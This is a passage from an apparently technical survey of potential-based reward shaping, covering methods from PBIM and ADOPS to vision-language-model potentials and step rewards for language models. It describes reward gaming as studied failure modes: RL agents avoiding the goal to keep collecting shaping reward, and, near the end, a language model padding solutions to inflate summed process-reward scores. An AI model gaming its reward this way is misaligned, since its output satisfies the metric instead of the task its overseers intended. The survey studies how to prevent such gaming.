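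In the PBIM paper, agents with the plain bonus and with unnormalised PBIM did not reach the goal, while normalised PBIM matched the agent without a bonus. The GRM paper changed the exploration schedule and trained for 5,000 episodes instead of 4,000. Q-learning without a bonus found the route after about 500 episodes, while the agent with the plain bonus needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. Only the agent without a bonus and both versions of GRM with D = 1 consistently finished with the perfect 13-move route. The normalised methods learned almost as fast as the agent without a bonus. This fits the problem with debts that a table cannot represent, since normalising makes the debts smaller.

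The third task, the long cliff, stretches the grid to 50 columns, so random exploration rarely reaches the goal and a bonus should help. In the PBIM paper, normalised PBIM had a significantly higher return than no bonus after 3,000 episodes, but no agent learned a stable policy, and average returns stayed below −100. In the GRM paper, with the same stated settings, the agent without a bonus was among the best, with a return of about 48, and every method came within about a step of the shortest route. The GRM paper does not explain the difference. The long cliff therefore provides little evidence that bonuses cancelled within the episode speed up learning, and the evidence for that comes mainly from DoorKey.

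### Repayments that grow with the length of the episode

The penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step after the agent earns it. At γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus from the first of 1,000 steps on the last step takes a penalty 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000, times the size of the bonus. If the agent earns a bonus of 1 on every step, the penalty on the last step is about 2.3 million, in a task where the goal may be worth 1.

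This is correct in theory. A deduction of 23,000 at the end of the episode is worth exactly 1 when discounted to the first step, so it cancels the bonus. But a learning agent also has to estimate values in the last few states, where the deduction is almost undiscounted, and its network has to fit this number alongside ordinary rewards. The problem is hard to see in DoorKey once the agent has learned the task. At γ = 0.99, a bonus grows by a factor of about 1.4 over 36 steps, but it would grow about 600-fold over a failed episode that runs the full 640 steps.

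In 2025, Forbes and colleagues ran PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps, and observed final rewards with magnitudes around 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to always stand still, and it never scored. The researchers now advise using PBIM only for short episodes with a discount factor close to 1.

If each bonus is subtracted after a fixed delay of D moves, the amount subtracted is only 1/γᴰ times the bonus. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 1.01 for a delay of one move, 1.11 for ten and 2.7 for a hundred. But the subtraction then follows closely on the bonus, so the agent learns sooner that the bonus is worth nothing overall. In DoorKey, a delay of ten moves balanced these two effects well. In Montezuma's Revenge, shorter delays worked better, and one move worked best.

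## 2025: guarantees for bonuses that depend on actions or on what the agent knows

An exploration bonus that is taken back after a single move has little time to influence the agent's behavior. Two other methods let the agent keep part of its bonus. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), from the 2025 paper in which Forbes and colleagues ran the Montezuma's Revenge tests, cuts a bonus only as much as needed to keep the best action best. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats the agent's knowledge as part of its state, so learning something new can raise the potential permanently.

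### How much bonus an action can safely carry

With a potential over states, the shaping rewards from room B of the corridor onward add up to −Φ(B), whichever way the agent goes. The repayment methods of 2024 have the same property. A bonus that gives a larger total for going back than for going forward therefore cannot be written in terms of such a potential, and any conversion into that form removes the difference.

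The bonus doesn't have to be removed entirely to preserve the best choice. Going forward from B is worth 9 and going back is worth 7.29, so going back remains the worse choice as long as its bonus exceeds the bonus for going forward by less than 1.71. Calculating this margin requires the actions' values, which ADOPS takes from the learner's own estimates.

The agent keeps its estimates of task reward and of bonus apart. V_E(s) is the task return it expects from state s under its current policy, Q_E(s, a) is the task return it expects after action a, and V_I(s) is the discounted sum of bonuses it expects. If a move to s' brings a bonus of F, the agent values the action at Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s'). It values the state as a whole at V_E(s) + V_I(s). ADOPS replaces F with F + F₂. Bahrpeyma gives the correction as

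F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F − ε) if Q_E < V_E,

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F) otherwise,

where ε is a small positive number. The first line applies to actions that are worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour. If the bonus would lift such an action to the value of the state or above, the correction pushes it back to ε below. The second line applies to actions that are at least as good as usual, and raises their reward if a poor bonus would make them look worse than the state as a whole.

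Suppose an agent always walks forward. Moving from B to C earns a bonus of 1, stepping back from B to A earns a bonus of 3, and no other move earns a bonus. For this agent, V_E(B) = 9, V_I(A) = 0.9, V_I(B) = 1 and V_I(C) = 0. Let ε = 0.01.

| In room B | Go forward | Go back |
|---|---|---|
| Task value Q_E | 9 | 7.29 |
| Bonus F | 1 | 3 |
| Discounted later bonuses γV_I(s') | 0 | 0.81 |
| Total without correction | 10 | 11.10 |
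| Correction F₂ | 0 | −1.11 |
| Total with correction | 10 | 9.99 |

The agent keeps 1.89 of the 3 for stepping back. Shuttling between B and A forever would have earned it 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, but now earns it 9.95, less than the 10 for going straight on. The total bonus is still 2.70 for going back and 1 for going forward. No potential over states could reproduce this dependence on the action.

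ADOPS also works in tasks without episodes, because nothing has to cancel by the end of an episode. It does not need the assumption that a bonus is independent of later actions, which had excluded empowerment from the 2024 methods.

### Stable policies and accurate estimates

The correction compares each action with the agent's current behaviour, so it is weaker when that behaviour is poor. Suppose the agent already shuttles between A and B. Its task value in B and the task value of stepping back are both zero, so the second line of the formula applies and the bonus of 3 stays. V_I(B) is now about 15.79. Going forward would total 9 + 1 = 10, and the correction adds 5.79, which makes it exactly equal to stepping back.

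The tie breaks once the agent goes forward on even a small share of its visits. V_E(B) then rises above the task value of stepping back, the first line of the formula keeps the value of stepping back below that of the state, and going forward becomes the better action. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee assumes that the training algorithm runs only stable policies once it has converged. This assumption seems to exclude shuttling, because any small deviation towards the goal leads the agent to stop shuttling.

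A second requirement is harder to meet in practice, because early in training the estimates of task value are all near zero and noise can determine which line of the formula applies. With the bonuses and V_I values from the table but V_E(B) = 0, the agent receives the whole bonus of 3 if the learner estimates the task value of stepping back at 0.01. If the estimate is −0.01, the correction is −2.81 and the agent receives 0.19. In a game with as few rewards as Montezuma's Revenge, the estimates could stay near zero for much of the training.

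Errors in the learner's value estimates also matter late in training. If the learner overestimates the task value of stepping back at 9.5, the correction leaves the full bonus on the wrong action. With a potential over states, a bad estimate may slow learning, but the gains and losses still cancel.

Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS did significantly better on Montezuma's Revenge than earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the agent kept the benefit of its exploration bonus, whereas earlier potential-style corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute the improvement to ADOPS preserving differences in the bonus between actions. That is plausible, because little of the bonus remains when it is repaid after one move. But the evidence comes from one game, and although a higher score shows that the bonus helped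 in training, it doesn't show that the best policy for the shaped game is also the best for the original.

### Knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues start from the observation that information can be valuable to an agent. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has meals worth 150 each, and otherwise the bush is empty. Moving between the plants has a reward of −5, and γ is 0.95. Eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush and staying there regardless of what is there is worth 280 on average. A caterpillar that checks the bush, and returns to the weed if the bush is empty, can expect 600.

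An agent that picks the best fixed policy for its current beliefs never leaves the weed, because 420 is more than 280. It doesn't consider that it could change its policy after seeing the bush. Lidayan and colleagues argue that common learning algorithms make the same mistake, apart from any random exploration they do, and that novelty bonuses help by correcting for it.

The formal model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its state consists of the ordinary state s_t and the history h_t, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. The agent begins with a probability for each task it might face and revises these probabilities as the history grows. A policy in this process chooses actions based on everything the agent has experienced, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best such policy, called Bayes-optimal, earns the most reward on average while it learns.

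The value of a state in this process has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the place is worth to an agent with only its initial knowledge, and the value of information is what the agent's history adds. Back at the weed, a caterpillar that has found food in the bush can expect −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845. This is 2,245 more than the initial 600, so the value of its information is 2,245. If it has found the bush empty, it can expect only 420, and the value of its information is −180. The average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 62.5.

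A potential may now depend on the history as well as the place, and the shaping reward becomes

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)).

Almost any measure of novelty or progress can serve as φ. The extra reward is not part of the history, because the agent knows the rule for it in advance and so learns nothing about the task from receiving it.

### An exact result for whole learning algorithms

In the corridor, let φ be the number of different rooms the agent has entered since training began. It starts at 1, and the first straight walk to G earns bonuses of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The agent has then visited every room, so each later move earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. The discounted bonuses total 1.916 for the first walk and −2.916 for the rest of an endless training run, which add up to −1, or −φ(h₀). An agent that wanders for a long time before finding C receives its positive bonuses later, but its total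 is also −1.

The shaping subtracts the same amount from the lifetime return of every learning algorithm, so the algorithm that learns best with the extra reward also learns best without it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only the potential form ensures this in every task. For any bonus that departs from that form by Δ on some move, they construct a task in which the right action is better by Δ/2 but the bonus shifts the comparison by Δ toward the wrong action. The 1999 argument alone does not prove the theorem, because rewards are part of the history.

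The result also covers algorithms that plan only k moves ahead. Their shortfall in the original task is at most 2γᵏ(φ_max + γR_max/(1 − γ)), where φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the task reward. For the corridor with the room count, this bound is about 0.97 at k = 50.

This is useful in meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer loop trains the learning algorithm itself on many tasks. It does not guarantee that the agent learns the best policy for each task. For example, a Bayes-optimal caterpillar with a low γ never checks the bush, because the chance of better food is not worth the delay.

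Lidayan and colleagues tested the result on slot machines with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the agent has ten pulls. The agent is a neural network with a memory, and the outer learner adjusts it over many such machines. Without shaping, the agents tried both arms too often, and the outer learner corrected this only gradually. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever arm paid first, and it was set to zero after the tenth pull. Over ten runs, shaping with this potential produced good agents sooner, and training still converged to the optimal strategy.

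When the outer learner received the pull count directly as a reward, its agents stuck too firmly to the first arm that gave a reward. If the poor arm happens to give a reward first, the pull-count reward makes it best to keep pulling that arm, whatever it gives later.

### A weaker result for ordinary training

Most agents train on one task in many short episodes and try to maximise the return of each episode. The history continues from one episode to the next, so the potential at the end of an episode is not zero and the agent's actions can affect it. Over an episode of N moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺφ(h_(t+N)) − φ(h_t), and the first term rewards the agent for whatever it has learned.

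Lidayan and colleagues prove a guarantee for potentials that never decrease and never exceed some limit. The increases in such a potential eventually become negligible, so for every ε > 0 there is a point in training after which the policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best policy for the task.

Suppose B again has a side door to a cupboard X, where the episode ends without reward, and let φ be 25 times the number of different rooms visited. The agent has already visited A, B, C and G, so φ is 100, and every episode counts as ten moves long, even if it ends earlier. Walking straight to G earns 8.1. Going into the cupboard earns nothing from the task but raises φ to 125. This adds 0.9¹⁰ × 25, or about 8.7, to the return, so the agent does better to go into the cupboard. After that, φ is 125 whatever the agent does, and walking straight to G is better by 8.1.

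The bonus intentionally changes the best policy for a while. If the terminal potential were zero, the cupboard would never look better than G, but the agent would also gain nothing overall by exploring. Lidayan and colleagues object to the 2024 repayment methods for this reason, since what an agent observes still has value after the episode ends.

The proof needs episodes of equal length. If an episode stops when the agent enters X or G, the final potential has weight 0.81 after two moves and 0.729 after three. With φ at 125, the cupboard then yields 101.25 and the straight walk 91.125 + 8.1 = 99.225. The agent would keep leaving by the cupboard forever, although there is nothing left to discover. The remedy is to add, when an episode ends early, the shaping rewards the agent would have received if the episode had run to full length with no further discoveries.

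The theorem also does not establish how long the misleading period lasts, and its proof covers only policies that the agent runs. If the agent never happens to open the cupboard, φ stays at 100, and the policy with the highest shaped return still leads to the cupboard.

### Levers, hills and televisions

The simplest test of the second result has a hundred levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers tried, and γ is 0.9. Pulling a new lever always earns 0.9 more than pulling an old one, which is enough to encourage exploration but small compared with 10. Over 32 runs, a deep Q-learning agent with this potential tried more levers than one that explored only at random, and it still learned to pull the right lever every time. An agent given a bonus for varied recent pulls kept switching between the right lever and others, because that maintained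 the bonus.

In Mountain Car, the car has to roll up one slope to gather momentum for the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of using the car's distance from the lowest point, with ten runs of each.

| Use of the distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Added directly as reward | The car climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the reward |
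| Potential over states | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far, smoothed | The car reached the goal sooner and went on doing so |

They suggest that the potential over states failed to help because the car loses reward each time it rolls back. The greatest distance so far never falls, so the car keeps its gains when it rolls back to gather speed. The smoothing moves the potential only halfway to a new record because the car sometimes beats its old distance by luck before it can do so reliably.

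The paper's last test recreates the noisy television in a row of eight states, with a task reward only at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent can press a button that sends it at random to one of the two. With a weight of at least 4, a curiosity bonus for prediction errors reliably trained a Q-learning agent to press the button and ignore the task reward. Using the prediction error as a history potential would not help, because the error rises whenever the agent watches the television and falls when it leaves.

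The bonus is therefore split into two parts. A fixed potential gives each state the error of a model that never changes, and a history potential records the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves. Over 20 runs, each part alone and both together helped the agent find the reward faster, and none led it to the television. The result for the fixed potential is weak evidence for the method, because its values were 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so they pointed roughly towards the reward. The history potential did not have this advantage.

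### Correcting the reward or enlarging the state

ADOPS takes a bonus as given and corrects it at each step, and its guarantee concerns the policies of the original task. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates used in the correction. A history potential needs no estimates, because its terms cancel regardless of the learner's estimates. However, the designer has to build the potential by hand, and for ordinary training it must be bounded and never decrease. The caterpillar's −180 shows that such a potential cannot track the true value of information, which drops when the news is bad.

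The cancellation also holds in a larger process than the designer's original one, so Bahrpeyma's caution about enlarged states applies here too. He lists the two results of Lidayan and colleagues separately, as exact preservation across tasks and eventual near-optimality within a single task.

Neither method removes the difficulty of learning from a changing reward. The Mountain Car agent observes its position and velocity but not its record distance, so the same move can earn different shaping rewards at different times. This variation disappears as the record approaches the edge of the track. The ADOPS correction changes whenever the learner's estimates do, and those estimates depend on the corrected reward.

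## 2021–2026: potentials taken from learned values and from vision-language models

ADOPS uses the learner's value estimates to correct a bonus. The same estimates can serve directly as a potential, as in the coarse-value method of 2010, but that method needs a designer to group the states first. Later methods need only a few subgoals or a single number from the designer. A 2026 method uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to judge progress. In all of these methods, the potential improves while the agent trains.

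### Subgoals that divide an episode

Assigning every state to a group is hardly possible when a robot's observation has 25 dimensions. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) therefore requires only a short ordered list of subgoals from people. The program starts a new segment of the episode whenever the agent reaches the next subgoal, so two subgoals give three segments. It learns one value V(z) for each segment z and uses it as the potential of every state the agent passes through during that segment.

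The program updates V(z) only when the agent reaches the next subgoal. It uses the coarse learner's 2010 rule, with the discounted task reward from the whole segment as the reward. After every move, the agent receives the shaping reward F = γV(z') − V(z), where z and z' are the segments it is in before and after the move.

In the corridor, C can be the only subgoal, with the goal as the end of the last segment. With αᵥ = 0.1, the two segments have values of 0.081 and 1 when the agent reaches C on its second walk, the same as in the 2010 method with A and B as one group. The methods differ if the agent then steps back from C to B. The 2010 method puts it back in the first group, with a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.081 − 1 = −0.93. With segments, the agent has already reached C, so it stays in the second segment and the shaping reward is only −0.1. Staying in the second segment suits a task in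 which the agent must fetch something and return the same way, but it gives less guidance in the corridor.

Okudo and Yamada collected subgoals from ten people for two navigation tasks, a grid of four rooms and pinball, in which the agent pushes a ball around obstacles. Five more people described in writing how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it, and all named the same two subgoals, getting into position to grasp the box and grasping it. The comparison methods used random subgoals, a fixed potential that was positive only at the subgoals, or no shaping.

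| Task and measure | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | Fixed potential at subgoals | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, episodes needed to get down to 50 steps | 33.0 | 36.3 | 59.6 | 51.8 |
| Pinball, episodes needed to get down to 500 steps | 115.3 | 147.3 | 157 | 163 |
| Robot arm, final success rate | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Random subgoals did nearly as well as subgoals chosen by people in the four-rooms task, where about 65% of the random ones lay on an optimal route. In pinball, only about 20% of the random subgoals lay on one. The robot-arm experiment had only five training runs per method. The agent with shaping reached a success rate of 0.6 about 30 training epochs sooner than the agent without it, but its lead was small by the end of training.

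In the four rooms and in pinball, grouping the states directly, as in 2010, worked better than using segments. Segments worked better only on the robot arm, where the researchers had no natural grouping and cut the state space into three parts. All segment values start at zero, so the method gives no help at the beginning of training.

Okudo and Yamada rely on the 2012 proof for policy invariance. They write that an updated value takes effect only in later episodes, which would keep the potential fixed within each episode. But their printed algorithm updates V(z) just before it computes the shaping reward for leaving z. Following it produces the same mismatch between gain and loss as in the 2010 method.

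### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, drop the groups and subgoals altogether. The potential of a state is a multiple η (eta) of the agent's current estimate of its value:

Φ(s) = ηV(s), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

The designer chooses only the number η. The estimate stands in for the optimal value function V*, the ideal potential.

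With this potential, the Q-learning target for action a in state s becomes

r(s, a) + γ(1 + η)E[V(s')] − ηV(s).

To find where the estimates settle, set Q(s, a) equal to this target and take the maximum over actions on both sides. The left side becomes V(s), and moving ηV(s) across gives

(1 + η)V(s) = maxₐ {r(s, a) + γE[(1 + η)V(s')]}.

This is the equation that defines V*, with (1 + η)V in its place. Therefore V(s) = V*(s)/(1 + η), and the potential settles at ηV*(s)/(1 + η). (The theorem as printed omits the η in the numerator, but the end of the proof has it.) Putting V back into the target gives

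Q(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − (η/(1 + η))V*(s).

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state. In room B of the corridor, η = 2 lowers the Q-values from 9 and 7.29 to 3 and 1.29. The room's value falls to a third of what it was, but the gap between the two actions stays at 1.71.

Whether the estimates reach this point is a separate question. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that they do if one update always brings any two tables of estimates closer together. Suppose the largest difference between the tables is d. After the update, the term −ηV(s) can contribute a difference of at most |η|d, and the term with the next state at most γ|1 + η|d. The tables therefore approach each other if |η| + γ|1 + η| is below 1, which holds for

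−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The upper limit is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Within this limit, shaping with a positive η can lower the state values by at most 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99, so the proof covers only very weak shaping.

The result is still notable because Devlin and Kudenko gave no convergence proof for a Q-table that learns under a changing potential. In this result, the potential and the table converge together to values that rank the actions correctly. But the proof assumes exact updates of the whole table with known transition probabilities, so it does not cover an agent that learns from samples or uses a neural network.

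The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger values of η can also work. In room C, with going forward as the only action, η = 2 gives V ← 10 − 2V if each update replaces the old estimate completely, and the estimate goes 10, −10, 30 and so on. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is V ← 0.7V + 1, which rises smoothly towards the correct value, 10/3. In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, where each step updated the whole table at once, the best η was roughly three times the proven limit and cut the number of updates needed by about 20%.

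### A faster learning rate in disguise

Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that the method has a simple equivalent when an agent learns only state values. The update with shaping is

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)].

An agent without shaping would make the same updates if its learning rate were 1 + η times larger and its rewards 1 + η times smaller. In the corridor with η = 2 and α = 0.1, the estimate for C rises to 1 on the first straight walk to G, and the estimate for B rises to 0.27 on the second, which is 9% of its final value of 3. Without shaping, the estimate for B would be 0.09 at that point, or 1% of its final value of 9. With a learning rate of 0.3, an unshaped agent's estimate for B would also reach 9% of its final value.

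For Q-values there is an additional term, (η/(1 + η))(Q(s, a) − V(s)). It is zero for the action with the highest estimated value and negative for the others, so a positive η lowers their estimates. Dividing the rewards by 1 + η would otherwise shrink the gaps between actions, and this term restores them. Adamczyk and colleagues describe the term as regularisation of these gaps, which usually means shrinking them, but here it widens them.

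They also show that no fixed potential produces the same updates, because the potential changes whenever the estimates do. But a table of estimates that starts at zero gives a potential of zero everywhere until the agent has found some task reward, so the method, like an outer loop, cannot help the agent find the first reward.

### Forty Atari games

The main test used a deep Q-network on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each setting. Adamczyk and colleagues tried η = 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and compared the best value for each game with no shaping. At their discount factor of 0.99, even the smallest η they tried is about a hundred times the proven limit.

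The best η raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games, and by more than 100% in five of them. It lowered the score in six games. The median score over all games rose from 45% to 60% of a human reference score, and η of about 2 did best overall. Negative values of η, which the theorem allows down to −1, did worse than even η = 10.

Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the scores favours the new method, yet in six games none of the settings matched the unshaped agent. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest setting η to zero in such games, but a user has to try the method first to know which games these are. The runs also used the same learning rate for every η, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from shaping and how much from a faster learning rate. The equivalence for state values suggests that a faster learning rate may be part of the effect.

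Deep Q-networks usually keep a second, slowly updated copy of the network to provide steadier targets. Adamczyk and colleagues found that the rapidly changing main network supplied a much better potential than this copy, the opposite of what they had expected. Shaping also helped in a continuous control task, swinging up a pendulum, over a wide range of η, with each value tested in 20 runs.

The 2012 proof covers a potential that may change at every move. Here the potential changes at every training update, and the program computes both terms of the shaping reward from the current estimates whenever it replays a stored move. Handling replay this way keeps the gain from entering a state matched with the loss from leaving it.

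### Adding a constant to the potential

Potentials taken from an agent's estimates rise and fall as a whole during training, and the overall level matters more than the theory suggests. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest case, a fixed potential plus a constant:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

The extra term, which Chen and colleagues used in 2024, raises every shaping reward by b except on the last move of an episode, where the terminal potential stays at zero. The potential ranks the states as before, and the optimal policy is the same for every b, but b determines what the agent learns from its first few moves.

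Suppose all Q-values start at Q₀. The first update for an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, all steps towards a higher potential, and no others, should meet this condition, so that the agent repeats a good step after trying it once. If each ordinary move has a task reward of r, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r removes both Q₀ and r from the condition.

Poorly chosen initial Q-values can prevent fast learning even with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. In a 25-by-25 grid with this potential, a tabular agent whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not found a stable route after 100,000 steps, while one that started at zero learned quickly. If the starting values are too high, each action at first turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks good, even if it is bad.

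Müller and Kudenko then varied b. In a grid where only the goal brought reward, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the b that the formula gives. Results were similar on two deep Q-learning tasks, with ten runs each. Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 per step, so by the formula, b should be negative. The agent learned faster with a zero or negative b than without shaping, and scored almost nothing with a positive b. Mountain Car gives −1 per step, so by the formula, b should be 1. That value produced the best policies, and of the values tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 let the agent solve the task reliably.

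The correction has a side effect at the end of an episode. With a reward of −1 per step, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except the terminal one, which stays at zero. The agent therefore gains an extra 20 on its last move. This is harmless in the full sum, but the agent also received this bonus when the time limit ended an episode far from the goal. In the grid, some runs kept returning to the place where that had happened, while the other runs learned very fast. The problem did not appear in the two deep-learning tasks.

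Müller and Kudenko also found that when a potential is positive and finely graded, such as one from a neural network, a small step forward can still earn a negative shaping reward, because discounting lowers the next state's potential by more than the step raises it. At γ = 0.9, an agent in a state with potential 8 must reach a state with potential above 8.89 to earn a positive shaping reward. They reduced the problem by using an exponential function of the original potential. They left potentials that change during training to later work, since Q-values learned under one potential may be too high or too low for the next.

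### A model that compares images

The same two researchers took up a changing potential in June 2026, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their method, VLM-PBRS, needs a camera image of the task and a one-line description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." It works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the program stores the images.
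2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of single images and asks the vision-language model which one is closer to the goal. The model may also answer that there is no difference.
3. A small network learns a score for each image from these answers. It assumes that the model prefers image 1 with probability e^x/(e^x + e^y), where x and y are the scores of the two images.
4. The program turns the score x into a potential of 0.9/(1 + e^(−x)), and sets the terminal potential to zero.
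5. It recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored moves, and the agent goes on learning.

A score of 0 gives a potential of 0.45 and a score of 1 gives 0.66. The potential cannot exceed 0.9, so the goal reward of 1 remains positive after shaping. Because of step 2, a run of a million steps uses only about 5,000 comparisons. The vision-language models, a 16-billion-parameter version of Ovis2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, are small enough to run on one graphics card.

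The tests used seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per method. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position. The main competing method, RL-VLM-F, learns scores from the same kind of comparisons but adds them directly to the reward. To measure the vision-language model's accuracy, the researchers took 100 images from expert runs of each task and had the model compare every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

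| Task | Correct answers | Scores used as potential | Scores added as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than task reward alone | About as good as the potential |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster, even than a hand-written dense reward | Interfered with learning |
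| Window open | 54.7% | Faster | About as good as the potential |
| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better | Fell below task reward alone |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better | Fell below task reward alone |

The first three tasks take place in a simulated kitchen. Learning was slower and less reliable there than in the other four tasks, even though the answers were better. In the other four, the Ovis2 model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second. Such a bias mostly cancels out because the program draws the pairs in random order.

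### When the model judges wrongly

To test the effect of bad judgement directly, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They ran the door task 20 times for each rate. Answers that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. When most answers were wrong, the agent at first did worse than without shaping, because the potential led it away from the door. It still eventually learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and finished ahead of the agent without shaping.

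This is a much harder test of recovery from misleading advice than the 2020 two-by-two grid, and it supports the claim that errors in a potential over states slow learning without changing the final policy. The researchers suggest that even a wrong potential makes the agent explore more efficiently.

The constant-shift result suggests another possible reason. Every potential in this method is positive, and the middle of the range is 0.45. Adding 0.45 to every potential has the same effect as starting a table of Q-values 0.45 higher, and this optimism makes an agent try more actions. A run with the same potential for every image would test this explanation, but the reported experiments vary only the accuracy and number of answers and the loss function.

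### Whether refitting keeps gains and losses matched

After every refit, VLM-PBRS recalculates both terms of each stored shaping reward with the newest network, instead of keeping each state's potential from the time of arrival as the 2012 proof requires. The potential added on entering a state therefore matches the potential subtracted on leaving it, and the 1999 theorem covers the shaped task between refits. This holds even if a refit happens in the middle of an episode, because the agent learns only from stored transitions.

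However, the agent's value estimates are out of date after each refit. The researchers write that frequent changes in the shaping reward may hinder convergence, and propose designing agents that allow for them. They did not compare different intervals between refits, which would show how much these changes matter.

Another option is to keep the potential fixed instead of refitting it. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) used frozen pretrained models to judge the progress of language agents. Seven such models correctly identified which of two partly completed attempts was further along 92.5% of the time on average. With judgments this accurate, a fixed potential may be good enough, and the agent's estimates do not have to keep adjusting to a changing one.

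## 2024–2025: step rewards for language models as changes in potential

Language models that solve maths problems in writing face the same kind of sparse reward as the agent in the corridor. A model may write hundreds of words before a program can check its answer. In 2024 and 2025, several research groups also rewarded the intermediate steps, and some treated that reward as a change in potential. In the most common kind of training, a reward of this form can make the updates less noisy but cannot teach the model to prefer one answer to another.

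### A written solution as a decision process

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation as a reinforcement learning decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or word fragment, though many researchers treat a whole reasoning step as one action. The language model is the policy. The next state is the old text with the new step added, so it is certain once the model has acted. The discount factor is usually 1, since every response has a limited length. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, when the model receives the outcome reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

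A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled every step of many solutions. Later groups replaced the human labels by having a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. This frequency estimates the chance of success from that step, so it is a natural candidate for a potential.

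Process reward models were already useful for choosing the best of many finished solutions, but they helped much less as training rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automatically trained models gave a gain of only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards.

### Why summing the scores pays for padding

Suppose the process reward model gives every step a score of 0.8 and the training program adds up the scores. A five-step solution gets 4, and the same solution padded to ten steps gets 8. The outcome reward adds at most 1, so a wrong ten-step solution gets more reward than a correct five-step one. The language model can keep raising its reward by restating what it has already written.

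The score can also be used as a potential, with rewards given only for changes in it. For example, the estimated chance of success might be 0.5 for the prompt alone and 0.8 after every step except the last. By convention, the potential of the finished response is zero.

| | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 4 | 8 |
| Change on the first step | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change on each middle step | 0 | 0 |
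| Change on the last step | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sum of changes | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A padding step does not change the estimate, so its reward is zero. The changes in potential telescope to minus the potential of the prompt, whatever the model writes.

As in any episodic task, this depends on setting the potential to zero at the end. Otherwise, the language model could earn extra reward by writing a wrong ending that the process reward model scores highly.

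### The potential becomes a baseline

Let a response have n steps, with s₀ as the prompt, sₙ as the finished text and R as the outcome reward. Without shaping, the undiscounted return from every step is R. With shaping, the return from step t is

R + [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = R + Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₜ) = R − Φ(sₜ).

A policy-gradient update multiplies this return by ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ), the direction that makes the step aₜ more likely. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(sₜ) ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) to the update. Its average over all the steps the model might write next is

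−Φ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇1 = 0,

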